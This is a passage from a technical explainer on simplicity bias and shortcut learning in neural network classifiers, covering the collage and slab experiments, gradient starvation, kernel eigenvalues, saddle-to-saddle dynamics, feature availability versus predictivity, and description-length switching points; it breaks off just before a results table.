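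With budgets up to 0.25, a network with 1,000 units per hidden layer learned to withstand every attack using only the 5-slabs. With budgets of 0.30 or more, it would have needed the 7-slabs as well, but training failed and the network did no better than chance. Adversarial training had spread the network's reliance over several simple features without adding any complex ones.

On the collages, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from about zero to between 98% and 99%. Shah and colleagues write that the networks still did not use the vehicles. The table for this experiment lists accuracies near 50% under the heading "CIFAR10-Randomized", which would mean the networks relied entirely on the vehicles. The heading is probably wrong and should refer to the shuffled digits instead.

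### From these datasets to failures in practice

Shah and colleagues suggest that their results may explain why image classifiers with excellent test scores fail when conditions change slightly. Their argument has four steps, some better supported than others.

| Step | Support in the 2020 paper |
| --- | --- |
| Spurious features are simpler than core features. | A hypothesis about real data |
| Networks rely exclusively on the simplest feature. | Experiments on the synthetic data and collages; a conjecture elsewhere |
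| A change to the simplest feature alone is therefore enough to ruin accuracy. | Follows from exclusive reliance; experiments on the same datasets |
| This is a major reason why real classifiers are fragile. | A conjecture |

The third step has direct evidence besides the shuffling test. Shah and colleagues searched for a single small pattern that would sharply reduce a network's accuracy when added to every image. For DenseNet121 on the collages, 99.3% of the pattern fell on the digit half. Relying on one feature makes such attacks easier, because a smaller change is enough. If a classifier weighed 50 equally informative features equally, an attacker would need a change about seven times as large (the square root of 50) to reverse its answer as for a classifier that used only one.

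The first two steps are harder to establish outside artificial data, because researchers cannot swap a bird's shape as cleanly as half of a collage. Spurious features need not be simple, as the memorised watermarks in Marty and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST illustrate. The Waterbirds network used more than the background, so it did not rely exclusively on one feature. The argument can hold without exclusive reliance, since a network that relies heavily on the background will still fail often when the background changes. In that case, however, the argument predicts a drop in accuracy rather than a collapse to chance. Shah and colleagues only "conjecture" that these pitfalls extend to other datasets and domains.

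### How extreme is the bias?

The simplicity bias in the collages is "extreme" partly because of how Shah and colleagues built them. The digits zero and one are easy to tell apart and always match the label, so a network can bring the loss close to zero by reading the digit alone. Training stopped once the loss fell below 0.01, when learning the vehicle could reduce it almost no further. The collages therefore show that networks fail to learn a complex feature when it is redundant. Only the noisy-feature experiments support the stronger finding that networks fail to learn a complex feature they need, and those used synthetic data and fully connected networks. Even there, 90% of the examples in the main experiment had a clear gap between the classes on the simple feature. In photographs, most features match the label only some of the time and have no such gap.

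The shuffling test also measures only reliance, so the vehicle might still be decodable from the network's activations.

A network's initial weights also affect which features it uses. Shah and colleagues took a network that already classified perfectly using 7-slabs and trained it on data that also had a linear feature. It ended up using both, even though the 7-slabs alone were enough. When they started instead from a blend of the original network's weights and random ones, with more than half the blend random, the network used only the linear feature.

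Morwani and colleagues repeated the collage experiment by training a small network on the output of a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The small network's predictions depended mostly on a single direction in the ResNet's activations, but replacing everything outside that direction still lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 94.2% and changed the logits by 39%.

The noisy-feature result may depend on the size of the training set, as Marty and colleagues' description-length account would predict. The noisy feature gives no information about one label in ten, which adds an average of 0.1 bits per label, or 4,000 bits over 40,000 examples. If a 7-slab rule takes more than 4,000 extra bits to describe, this account would explain why the networks use the noisy feature, and with a large enough training set they should use the slabs instead.

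*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) found a similar effect with strings of bits. Each string contained two parity features. One matched the label 85% of the time, and the other varied in length and reliability. With at least 80,000 training examples, fully connected networks and transformers (the architecture behind most language models) learned to use the more reliable feature in every case, even when it was longer. But when the strings combined five short features, each matching the label 60% of the time, with one long feature that always matched it, neither network could learn the long feature from 8,000 examples once it reached 10 to 14 bits, depending on the length of the short ones. With unlimited fresh examples, the fully connected networks improved, while the transformers often did worse.

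## Why gradient descent favours the simple feature

The experiments on collages and slabs show which feature a network ends up using, but not how gradient descent leads to that result. An explanation must cover both why one feature gets ahead early in training and why the others don't catch up.

### Gradient starvation

Take a classifier with two classes, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, whose logit *f*(*x*) is positive when it favours the first class. The *margin* of an example, *m* = *y f*(*x*), is positive if the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and gradient descent moves the weights θ in proportion to

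$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\; y\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta}$$

The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.12 at a margin of 2 and about 0.00005 at a margin of 10. It multiplies the update to every weight, including weights that could have detected some other feature. Once the network has used the digit to reach a margin of 10 on a collage, that collage's update to the weights that might detect vehicles is about 11,000 times smaller than at a margin of 0.

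*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*. In its simplified model, one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some, and the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a definition. They treat a very wide network as a linear function of its weights, so that its outputs on the training images are Φθ for a fixed matrix Φ. With the labels on the diagonal of a matrix *Y*, they split *Y*Φ into *USV*ᵀ by singular value decomposition. Each row of *V*ᵀ is a "feature", *s_j* is its strength, and *U_ij* is its weight in example *i*. The network's response to the feature, *z_j*, is the sum of the examples' margins, each multiplied by that weight. If training also penalises large weights with a term (λ/2)‖θ‖², it ends at

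$$z_j^* = \frac{s_j^2}{\lambda}\sum_i U_{ij}\,\alpha_i^*, \qquad \alpha_i^* = \frac{1}{1+e^{m_i}}$$

Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Making feature 1 stronger lowers the network's final response to feature 2, even though feature 2 has not changed. A stronger feature 1 raises the margins, which shrinks the α's, and the response to feature 2 is a sum of those same α's. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the examples. If each feature had its own examples, strengthening one would not lower the response to the other.

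This theorem shows only that the starved feature ends with a smaller response, not that it has none. The paper's abstract describes features that "fail to be discovered", but its conclusion says only that starvation could slow their learning.

A small experiment in the same paper shows how abruptly the effect can set in. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. When a slight shift of the points opened a narrow gap between the classes along the horizontal axis, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not bring the curve back. (Their own remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large logits.)

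Starvation fits the results on the ordinary collages well, because a network that uses the digit makes no errors that learning the vehicle could correct. It fits Shah and colleagues' noisy-feature experiment less well, because the simple feature there carried no information about roughly 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples, so the gradient from those examples should have stayed large. Starvation may have left only those 4,000 examples for learning the slabs, and memorising them may have been easier than learning a 7-slab rule from so few.

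### A worked example

The factor 1/(1 + e^m) slows the learning of all features alike, so it can't explain why one is learned faster than another. That difference can arise from the features' strengths. Suppose every image consists of two numbers, 2*y* and *y*, which both determine the label perfectly but have strengths 2 and 1.

A linear classifier computes *f* = *w*₁·2*y* + *w*₂·*y*, so every image has the margin *m* = 2*w*₁ + *w*₂. With very small steps, gradient descent follows

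$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = \frac{2}{1+e^m}, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^m}$$

Let *g* be the total of 1/(1 + e^m) accumulated over training so far. If both weights start at zero, then *w*₁ = 2*g* and *w*₂ = *g*. The two features contribute 2*w*₁ = 4*g* and *w*₂ = *g* to the margin, a ratio of 4 to 1 throughout training. This is the square of their 2-to-1 ratio in strength, because the stronger feature gets a larger gradient and its weight then multiplies a larger number.

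Now replace each weight by a square, *w*₁ = *u*₁² and *w*₂ = *u*₂². This is a crude stand-in for a network with two layers, in which a feature reaches the output through a product of two weights. The chain rule adds a factor of 2*u*:

$$\frac{du_1}{dt} = \frac{4u_1}{1+e^m}, \qquad \frac{du_2}{dt} = \frac{2u_2}{1+e^m}$$

Each *u* now grows in proportion to its own size, so growth is exponential: *u*₁ = *u*₀e^(4g) and *u*₂ = *u*₀e^(2g), where *u*₀ is the common starting value. With *u*₀ = 0.01, *u*₁ reaches 1 when e^(4g) = 100. At that moment e^(2g) = 10, so *u*₂ is 0.1. The contributions are 2 × 1² = 2 and 0.1² = 0.01, a ratio of 200 to 1.

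Most of the stronger feature's advantage comes from the small starting value. Since *u*₂² = *u*₀*u*₁, the ratio of the contributions is always 2*u*₁/*u*₀. With a smaller start, both features grow exponentially for longer before either has any effect on the loss, and the stronger feature's lead grows throughout.

| Starting value *u*₀ | Contribution of feature 1 when *u*₁ = 1 | Contribution of feature 2 | Ratio |
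| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.01 | 200 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.001 | 2,000 to 1 |

Starvation then keeps the second feature from catching up. With *u*₀ = 0.01, the gradient factor has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.12 by the time *u*₁ reaches 1. The second feature contributes 1 to the margin only when *u*₁ reaches 100, at which point the first feature contributes 20,000. In theory the model eventually learns the second feature, but no real training run would last long enough for it to matter.

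The example is about a feature's strength, which is different from its simplicity. The two are linked because a complex feature often gives a unit little consistent gradient at the start of training. In the tiny dataset from earlier, *v* averages zero in both classes, so a linear weight on *v* would get no consistent gradient, while a weight on *u* would grow at once.

The 200-to-1 result depends on the architecture as well as the initial weights, because the squared weights connect each feature to the output separately. In a two-layer linear network whose hidden units each receive both numbers, those units would align with the direction (2, 1), and the ratio would stay near 4 to 1 however small the initial weights.

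### Directions with large eigenvalues

The linear half of the example resembles a very wide network in the *neural tangent kernel* approximation. If the initial weights are suitably scaled, each weight needs to move less as the network gets wider, until the output is effectively a linear function of the weights. The kernel *K*(*x*, *x*′) is the inner product of the output's gradients at two images. It measures how much a training step on one image changes the output on the other.

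An eigenvector *v_i* of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across the training images that gradient descent learns independently of the other patterns. With squared-error loss and an initial output of zero, the part of the labels *Y* along *v_i* that the network has still to learn at time *t* is

$$\langle v_i,\, Y - f_t\rangle = e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,\langle v_i,\, Y\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate and λ_i the eigenvalue. If two patterns have eigenvalues 10 and 1, then by the time the error in the faster one has fallen to 1%, the error in the slower one is still at 63%.

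According to the formula, some errors take longer to disappear than others, but every error with a nonzero eigenvalue eventually does. This applies only to errors on the training images. When two features fit the same labels, a network can eliminate all of those errors and still respond more strongly to one feature than the other in new images, as the linear classifier does with its 4-to-1 split.

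The reason the large eigenvalues belong to simple patterns depends on the architecture. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) cites several studies finding that the kernels of commonly used architectures strongly favour simple functions. One example is the slow learning of high-frequency waves that Basri and colleagues calculated. Hermann and colleagues also use the kernel in a theorem about ReLU networks.

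Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, ask when a shortcut occupies one of the leading directions. They analyse a linear network on data that form clusters, with a few large clusters for images that contain the shortcut and small ones for the exceptions. If cluster *k* holds a share π_k of the data, the cluster centres μ_k are perpendicular to one another, and σ² is the average variance within clusters, the direction towards μ_k has eigenvalue

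$$\lambda_k = \sigma^2 + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$$

and, after training with squared error, a weight of size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

Suppose all the centres have length 1, and one cluster has 45% of the data while another has 5%. If σ² is 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.55 and the final weights are about 0.47 and 0.09, a ratio of roughly 5 to 1. If σ² is only 0.01, the eigenvalues are further apart in relative terms, at 0.46 and 0.06, but the final weights are closer, at about 0.98 and 0.83. A large cluster can therefore lead early in training whether or not the images within clusters vary much, but it keeps a large advantage at the end only if they vary a lot.

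Lim and colleagues use this result to argue against the view that shortcuts come mainly from cross-entropy's tendency to keep enlarging margins. They prove that a linear network trained with an extremely strong penalty on its logits learns the same balance of features as one trained with squared error. That balance still favours the large clusters.

Lim and colleagues' theory attributes a feature's dominance to how often it appears. This would apply to the common backgrounds in Waterbirds but explains little about the collages, where every image contains both features. To test the idea on a real network, they measured how closely different labellings of the images lined up with the leading eigenvectors of a pretrained ResNet-18's kernel. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits classified here by hair colour, the shortcut labels lined up better than the true labels. However,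 they had picked the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on the test set. The comparison therefore shows that the kernel favours what the network learned, but it is weaker evidence that the kernel could have predicted it. They also acknowledge that eigenvalues can be a misleading guide to the end of training when the cluster centres differ in length.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for the head start. If a share α of the training images follows the spurious correlation, and the spurious and core features have strengths β_s and β_c, the spurious feature leads at first when

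$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

The factor 2α − 1 is the correlation between the spurious feature and the label. In Waterbirds, where α is 95%, the background would need to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. At 75% it would need to be twice as strong, and at 50% no strength would be enough. The theorem covers only an initial period of training, when the network tends to get the exceptions wrong, and it does not specify how to measure the two strengths.

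The same paper shows the head start in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Fazla and Hashemi separated landbirds from their land backgrounds by hand and recorded the network's logits for each part during training. The background logits settled much sooner than the bird logits.

### Learning in stages from small weights

The squared weights in the worked example behave differently from a kernel because their growth depends on their current size. Networks that start with small weights share this property, and their loss often has long plateaus between sudden drops.

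Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, attribute the plateaus to *saddles*. At a saddle the gradient is zero, but the loss still falls in some directions, so gradient descent slows down nearby and then escapes. Setting all the weights to zero usually gives a saddle. Other saddles depend on the network's width, which is its number of units. A unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head (the component of a transformer that combines information from different parts of its input). They prove that the best solution available to a narrow network reappears as a point of zero gradient, typically a saddle, in any wider network of the same design. Training can therefore pass close to the best solution with one unit, then the best with two, and so on.

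A feature is then simple if it needs few units. In ReLU networks, few units produce few bends in the output, so this definition is close to Shah and colleagues' count of linear pieces. By this measure too, *u* in the tiny dataset is simpler than *v*.

For two-layer linear networks, Zhang and colleagues derive a general form of the arithmetic in the worked example. Let the initial weights have size ε, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two largest strengths in the correlation between inputs and targets. When the weights along the strongest direction reach a size of about 1, those along the next have a size of order

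$$\varepsilon^{\,1 - s_2/s_1}$$

With ε = 0.01 and strengths of 2 and 1, this gives 0.1, the value of *u*₂ above. With strengths of 1 and 0.9, it gives 0.63, so features of similar strength hardly separate.

In other networks, growth rates differ between units rather than between directions. In *linear self-attention*, a simplified attention layer without the softmax, each head's early growth roughly follows *dv*/*dt* = *v*², so the head with the largest initial weights outgrows the rest even if all the features are equally strong. As this difference implies, adding heads in simulations narrowed the gaps between initial values and shortened the plateaus, whereas widening a linear network changed little.

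Not every network learns in stages. Large random initial weights shorten the plateaus and weaken the pattern. Networks with the tanh activation function need not follow it even from small weights. A linear network with a single output doesn't follow it either, because one hidden unit can already represent everything the network could learn. Most of the mathematics concerns two-layer networks, though Zhang and colleagues also saw stages in simulations of deeper ones. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) begins to extend the theory to deeper networks. It shows that the best route away from zero weights favours a single direction in the deeper layers. The largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, which is only a factor of 2 at the sixteenth layer.

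According to this explanation, a network learns a complex feature late, and only if the simpler features have left some error for it to remove. In the collages, the simpler features leave almost no error.

### Early clusters that later dominate

The stages describe how many units are active but not which features they detect. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, examine the directions of individual neurons. While all the weights are small, every logit is close to zero and every example has the same gradient factor of one half. The neurons then barely influence one another, and each follows the gradient of one function of its input weights *v*:

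$$G(v) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\phi(v, x_i)$$

Here φ(*v*, *x*) is the neuron's output on an image, so *G* measures how well that output agrees with the labels. Neurons that turn towards the directions where *G* is most strongly positive or negative grow fastest, and the others stay so small that they hardly affect the network's output. The number of favoured directions depends on the data, not the network's width, so a network with thousands of neurons can behave like one with a handful. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove this for general datasets while the weights are still small, assuming a slightly smoothed ReLU and a few technical conditions.

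Tsoy and Konstantinov's result for late training requires a special dataset with four clusters. The first class has clusters centred on 1 and −1 along one axis, and the second has clusters at the same positions along a perpendicular axis, so no straight line separates the classes. The neurons gather around the four cluster directions, and with further training all other directions shrink towards zero relative to these. The proof assumes that a network with four neurons ends up in the same symmetrical arrangement, an assumption they support with simulations.

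The worked example has the same late trend. If *u*₁ grows from 1 to 2, the stronger feature's contribution rises from 2 to 8 and the weaker one's from 0.01 to 0.02, so the ratio doubles to 400 to 1.

To look for this in images, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of the collages in which each digit always appeared with the same class of photograph. They made the initial weights 32 times smaller than usual. At intervals during training, they trained a simple classifier to predict the photograph's class from the activations of the last hidden layer, using new collages that paired digits and photographs at random. The simple classifier's accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with around 90% for the same training recipe on the photographs alone, and fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256.

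That drop came from a simple classifier with a mild penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the weights became about 50 times larger. The photograph's features were apparently still present but had become weak relative to the digit's. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest stopping training early or adding normalisation layers, which would limit how far the simple features can outgrow the rest.

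Morwani and colleagues prove that such growth can lead a network to use only the simple feature. They distinguish a *lazy* regime, in which the weights hardly move and the kernel approximation holds, from a *rich* regime, in which neurons change direction. In both, long training with cross-entropy tends towards the classifier with the largest margin for a given size of weights, but the regimes measure size differently. In the worked example, the lazy rule is to minimise *w*₁² + *w*₂² while keeping 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ at 1 or more, and the solution uses both features in the 4-to-1 split. With squared weights, the quantity to minimise is *u*₁² + *u*₂² = *w*₁ + *w*₂, and the solution is *w*₁ = 0.5 and *w*₂ = 0, which leaves out the second feature. Their theorem gives the same result for ReLU networks in the rich regime, provided that the gap between the classes on the simple feature is large enough.

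### Delay or permanent neglect

These results differ in what they assume and in what they predict for the weaker or more complex feature.

| Source | Main assumptions | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Very wide network in the kernel approximation; two overlapping features of unequal strength; cross-entropy | A permanently smaller response, though not zero |
| Lim and colleagues | Linear network; clustered data that are nearly separable; infinite width for the result on speed | Delay, then a lasting but partial disadvantage |
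| Fazla and Hashemi | Kernel approximation; a spurious feature that is common and strong enough | Delay at the start; no prediction for the end |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly two layers; small initial weights, or others that make the network act like a narrower one; no need for separable data | Delay for as long as some error remains |
| Tsoy and Konstantinov | Two layers; small initial weights; any width large enough to find the favoured directions; four symmetrical clusters for the late result | Negligible influence early, shrinking towards zero relative to the favoured directions |
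| Morwani and colleagues | One infinitely wide hidden layer in the rich regime; one feature that separates the classes with a single cut; training that converges | Permanent and complete neglect |

Practical image classifiers meet none of these conditions exactly. They have many layers, finite width and initial weights that are neither vanishingly small nor in the lazy regime, and their training stops long before the limits that the theorems describe. On Waterbirds, the network seems to learn about the bird late rather than ignore it completely. The background rule misclassifies some training images, so the loss still has a gradient that favours using the bird, and the worst-group accuracy of Sagawa and colleagues' network rose well above its level after one epoch. Once the network had fitted every training image, the remaining loss was too small for it to learn much more about birds.

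## How complexity and reliability decide which feature wins

Several of the theories above explain a feature's head start by its strength. Hermann and colleagues object that strength, as Pezeshki and colleagues define it, mixes predictivity (how reliable a feature is) with availability (how easy it is to extract). It is reasonable for a network to favor a strong feature because it is reliable. To find out when networks favor a feature more than its predictivity justifies, Hermann and colleagues built datasets in which they could vary either property without changing the other.

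### Setting availability and predictivity separately

Each example starts as two numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Both are normally distributed with variance 1. Their means are μ_s and μ_c in one class and −μ_s and −μ_c in the other. The sign of each number predicts the class, and its μ determines how accurately. A μ of 1.28 gives 90% accuracy and a μ of 1.04 gives 85%. Within each class, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6.

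The network never sees these numbers directly. It receives 100 inputs,

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

where w_s and w_c are fixed random directions of length 1. The amplification α controls availability. Doubling α_s makes the shortcut vary twice as widely in the input but does not change how well it predicts the class. Hermann and colleagues also vary availability by "nesting" a feature, which means passing it through random nonlinear layers that the network must then undo.

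To measure reliance, they test the trained network on a grid of 900 points that covers all combinations of high and low z_s and z_c:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of points and ŷ is the network's predicted class, coded as 0 or 1. A network that relies only on the shortcut scores 1, one that relies only on the core feature scores −1, and one that relies on both equally scores 0.

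Some reliance on the shortcut can be correct, because it carries information. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best possible classifier, which linear discriminant analysis (LDA) provides for this kind of data:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

The correction has a larger effect than the predictivities alone would imply. The optimal weights on z_s and z_c are in the ratio (μ_s − 0.6μ_c) to (μ_c − 0.6μ_s). If the shortcut is right 85% of the time and the core feature 90%, this ratio is 0.27 to 0.66, so the shortcut should get only about 40% as much weight as the core feature. If the shortcut is right only 78% of the time, its optimal weight is almost zero, because the noise it shares with the core feature cancels out what it adds.

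Hermann and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 3,200 examples and averaged the results over ten runs. When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive than the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased when the shortcut was 64 times as amplified as the core feature and predicted the label correctly 85% of the time. Networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than linear ones, and nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut also increased the bias.

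### Why a linear model can weigh the features correctly

The linear networks had a small bias, while in the previous section's worked example, a feature twice as strong as another had four times the influence on a linear classifier. These results seem to conflict, but the two cases differ in whether the classes overlap.

In the worked example, either feature separated the classes perfectly, so countless weightings classified every image correctly, and the path of gradient descent determined which one the model learned. In Hermann and colleagues' data, no weighting gets every example right. Larger weights make the wrong answers more confident, which increases the loss on them, so the total loss has a single minimum at finite weights.

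At that point, amplification has no effect on the answers. Suppose the best possible score is β_s z_s + β_c z_c. A linear model with weights v_s and v_c computes v_s α_s z_s + v_c α_c z_c, so it matches the best score when v_s = β_s/α_s and v_c = β_c/α_c. With predictivities of 85% and 90%, β_s is 0.84 and β_c is 2.06. If α_s is 64 and α_c is 1, weights of about 0.013 and 2.06 cancel the amplification.

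The model still needs time to learn the core feature. Plain gradient descent learns each feature at a rate roughly proportional to α², so here it learns the core feature about 4,000 times more slowly than the shortcut. A linear model would therefore also favour the shortcut if training stopped early. A ReLU network has the additional problem that it can bend its boundary to fit individual examples. Many different functions then fit the 3,200 training examples about equally well, so availability can probably affect which one the network learns again.

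Hermann and colleagues also prove a difference between linear and ReLU networks, using the neural tangent kernel for very wide networks with one hidden layer. They calculate how much the pattern of the network's outputs would change if feature 1 or feature 2 became slightly more amplified. In a linear network, the two features have equal effects at any amplification. In a ReLU network, the difference between the effects has the same sign as

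$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

where *a* is the amplification. The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *a*μ. Between equally predictive features, the more available one always wins. With μ at 1.04 for the shortcut and 1.28 for the core feature, the shortcut wins once it is about 1.24 times as amplified.

The part of this theorem about linear models is weaker than it sounds. A linear kernel has only one direction with a nonzero eigenvalue, so amplifying a feature rescales the whole output, and the measure ignores overall scale. By the same formulas, a feature with twice the amplification still contributes four times as much to the output, as in the worked example. The experiments and the argument from overlapping classes are better evidence that linear models can weigh features correctly.

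The ReLU half of the theorem assumes a simplified kernel and very little variation within each class, a limit in which both features are nearly perfect predictors, so the threshold of 1.24 is only a rough guide. The two features' effects also first differ in the ninth derivative, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

### Object size as availability

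The simplest way to amplify a feature in an image is to make it bigger. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested this with ten features: four coloured circles, three shapes and three textures. Each training image showed two of these features on a black background, and each pair was a class. They trained a ResNet-18 on five such classes, then showed it new pairs that combined features from different classes and counted which class it chose.

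The network's preference for a feature rose linearly with the number of pixels it covered. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the ranking reversed. Colour, shape and texture had no consistent advantage once size was equal. Wolff and Wolff then kept the size of the blue circle constant and made it a worse cue by varying its hue from image to image, shifting its hue towards that of the green circle, or leaving it out of some images of its class. Each change lowered the network's preference for it.

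Hermann and colleagues adapted the design to compare a ResNet-18 with the optimal classifier. Each image shows a circle and a square, coloured according to z_s and z_c. When each feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, the network's bias towards the circle grew as the circle became larger relative to the square. At a size ratio of four, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle was less predictive than the square.

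The size of a feature in the test image complicates Wolff and Wolff's measure, because a large feature may win regardless of what the network learned. Wolff and Wolff demonstrate this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using test images that give an object the texture of a different one. The network chose the shape in 21% of the cases where it picked either the shape or the texture. Without changing the network, they raised that to 66% by masking the texture outside the object's outline, and to 88% by also shrinking the object by half.

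Researchers can't set a feature's amplification in photographs, so they need other ways to estimate availability. Lim and colleagues propose the kernel alignment described earlier. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses the share of pixel variance that a feature accounts for. In a version of Colored MNIST where colour matches the label 90% of the time, colour accounts for 25.4% of the variance, which the paper gives as the reason networks learn it early. This measure doesn't require a trained network, but it captures only amplification, so it would overestimate the availability of a feature that varies widely but is hard to decode.

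Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time and the background did so to varying degrees. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell far more than it would for an optimal classifier. They found the same pattern in CelebA portraits labelled "attractive" or not, with smiling as the second feature. Predictivity did not explain the networks' behaviour, so they inferred by elimination that the second feature was more available. They then tested this more directly by altering the Waterbirds images. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on the mismatched birds.

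### The number of images at which a complex rule pays off

These experiments held the amount of training data constant. Marty and colleagues predict that the winner changes as the dataset grows. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of the training labels, which has two parts: the bits needed to describe a rule, *L*, and the bits needed to correct the rule's uncertainty about each image, ℓ. For *N* images the total is

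$$J(N) = L + N\ell$$

The first part is a fixed cost and the second grows with the data. A simple rule has a small *L*, and an accurate one has a small ℓ. If the shortcut is simpler and the core feature more accurate, the totals are equal when

$$L_{\text{short}} + N\ell_{\text{short}} = L_{\text{core}} + N\ell_{\text{core}}$$

and solving for *N* gives the switching point:

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{short}}}{\ell_{\text{short}} - \ell_{\text{core}}}$$

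In an invented example, the shortcut takes 100 bits plus 0.2 bits per image, and the core rule takes 1,000 bits plus 0.02 bits per image. The core rule takes fewer bits in total when there are more than 900/0.18 = 5,000 images.

| Training images | Shortcut | Core rule | Shorter description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 300 bits | 1,020 bits | Shortcut |
| 5,000 | 1,100 bits | 1,100 bits | Equal |
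| 20,000 | 4,100 bits | 1,400 bits | Core rule |

If the core rule took 1,900 bits to describe instead, the switch would come at 10,000 images. If the shortcut were less reliable and needed 0.38 bits per image, the switch would come at 2,500. When both features fit every label, as in Shah and colleagues' collages, the denominator is zero and no amount of data produces a switch, so collecting more collages of the same kind would not make a network use the vehicle.

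### Testing the switching point on Colored MNIST

Marty and colleagues tested the formula on their version of Colored MNIST, which lets them choose what share of the labels to flip. The images come from two environments. In one, low digits are usually green and high digits red, and in the other the colours are reversed. A rule based on colour alone is right 75% of the time if 75% of the images come from the first environment, but no better than chance if the environments are equally common.

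Some versions include the watermarks described earlier, with a separate bank of patterns for each environment. A network that has memorised the banks can use the watermark to determine which label each colour indicates, and so predict every label, including the flipped ones.

The researchers estimated the description length of each rule by prequential coding, training networks on one feature at a time. They then trained separate networks on datasets of different sizes with all the features present. To find the observed switch, they shuffled each feature across the test images and looked for the dataset size at which shuffling the second feature began to hurt performance more than shuffling the first.

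In the first scenario, colour was right 75% of the time, the digit was always right, and there was no watermark. The colour rule then uses about 0.81 bits per image, while a perfect digit rule uses none beyond its description. As the formula predicts, networks relied on colour when they were trained on few images and on the digit when they were trained on many.

In the second scenario, more data eventually made the networks less robust. The environments were equally common, 15% of the labels were flipped, and each bank held 50 watermarks. A digit rule was simpler than the watermark rule but could be right only 85% of the time, which left about 0.61 bits of uncertainty about each image's label. Reliance on the digit rose with dataset size, peaked, and then fell as the networks switched to the watermarks. A network trained on the larger datasets would therefore do worse on images from a new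 environment with unfamiliar watermarks.

To see the same effect in the invented example, suppose a third rule takes 10,000 bits plus 0.005 bits per image and works only in the training environments. It overtakes the core rule at 9,000/0.015 = 600,000 images, so the core rule wins only between 5,000 and 600,000 images. The upper limit exists because the third rule can predict some labels that the core rule leaves unexplained.

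Marty and colleagues repeated the experiment with different levels of colour reliability and label noise and different numbers of watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, and they were also close to equal. Noisier colours made networks abandon colour sooner, and larger banks of watermarks delayed the switch away from the digit. (One figure caption in the paper has the effect of complexity backwards, but the equation and the main text agree.)

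This is a demanding test, because the researchers predicted which feature would win from how networks learned each feature alone. But it covered a narrow range of cases. All the networks were fully connected with two hidden layers, and each candidate rule used a separate set of features. The formula also predicts an abrupt switch, whereas the networks moved gradually from one feature to the other and probably combined them in between. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the penalty on complex rules, so networks would switch to the core feature earlier, but they did not test this.

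### When training time runs out

The switching-point formula assumes that the learner finds the shortest description, however long that takes. Paren's experiments, which use strings of bits rather than images, show what can happen when training time is limited. The label is the parity of about half the bits, and the network has to discover which half, so the feature becomes less available as the strings get longer.

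Paren trained transformers either for a fixed 10,000 steps or for a number of steps proportional to the size of the dataset, so that the network saw each example about 320 times. For strings of 18 bits, where guessing gives 50%, the results were:

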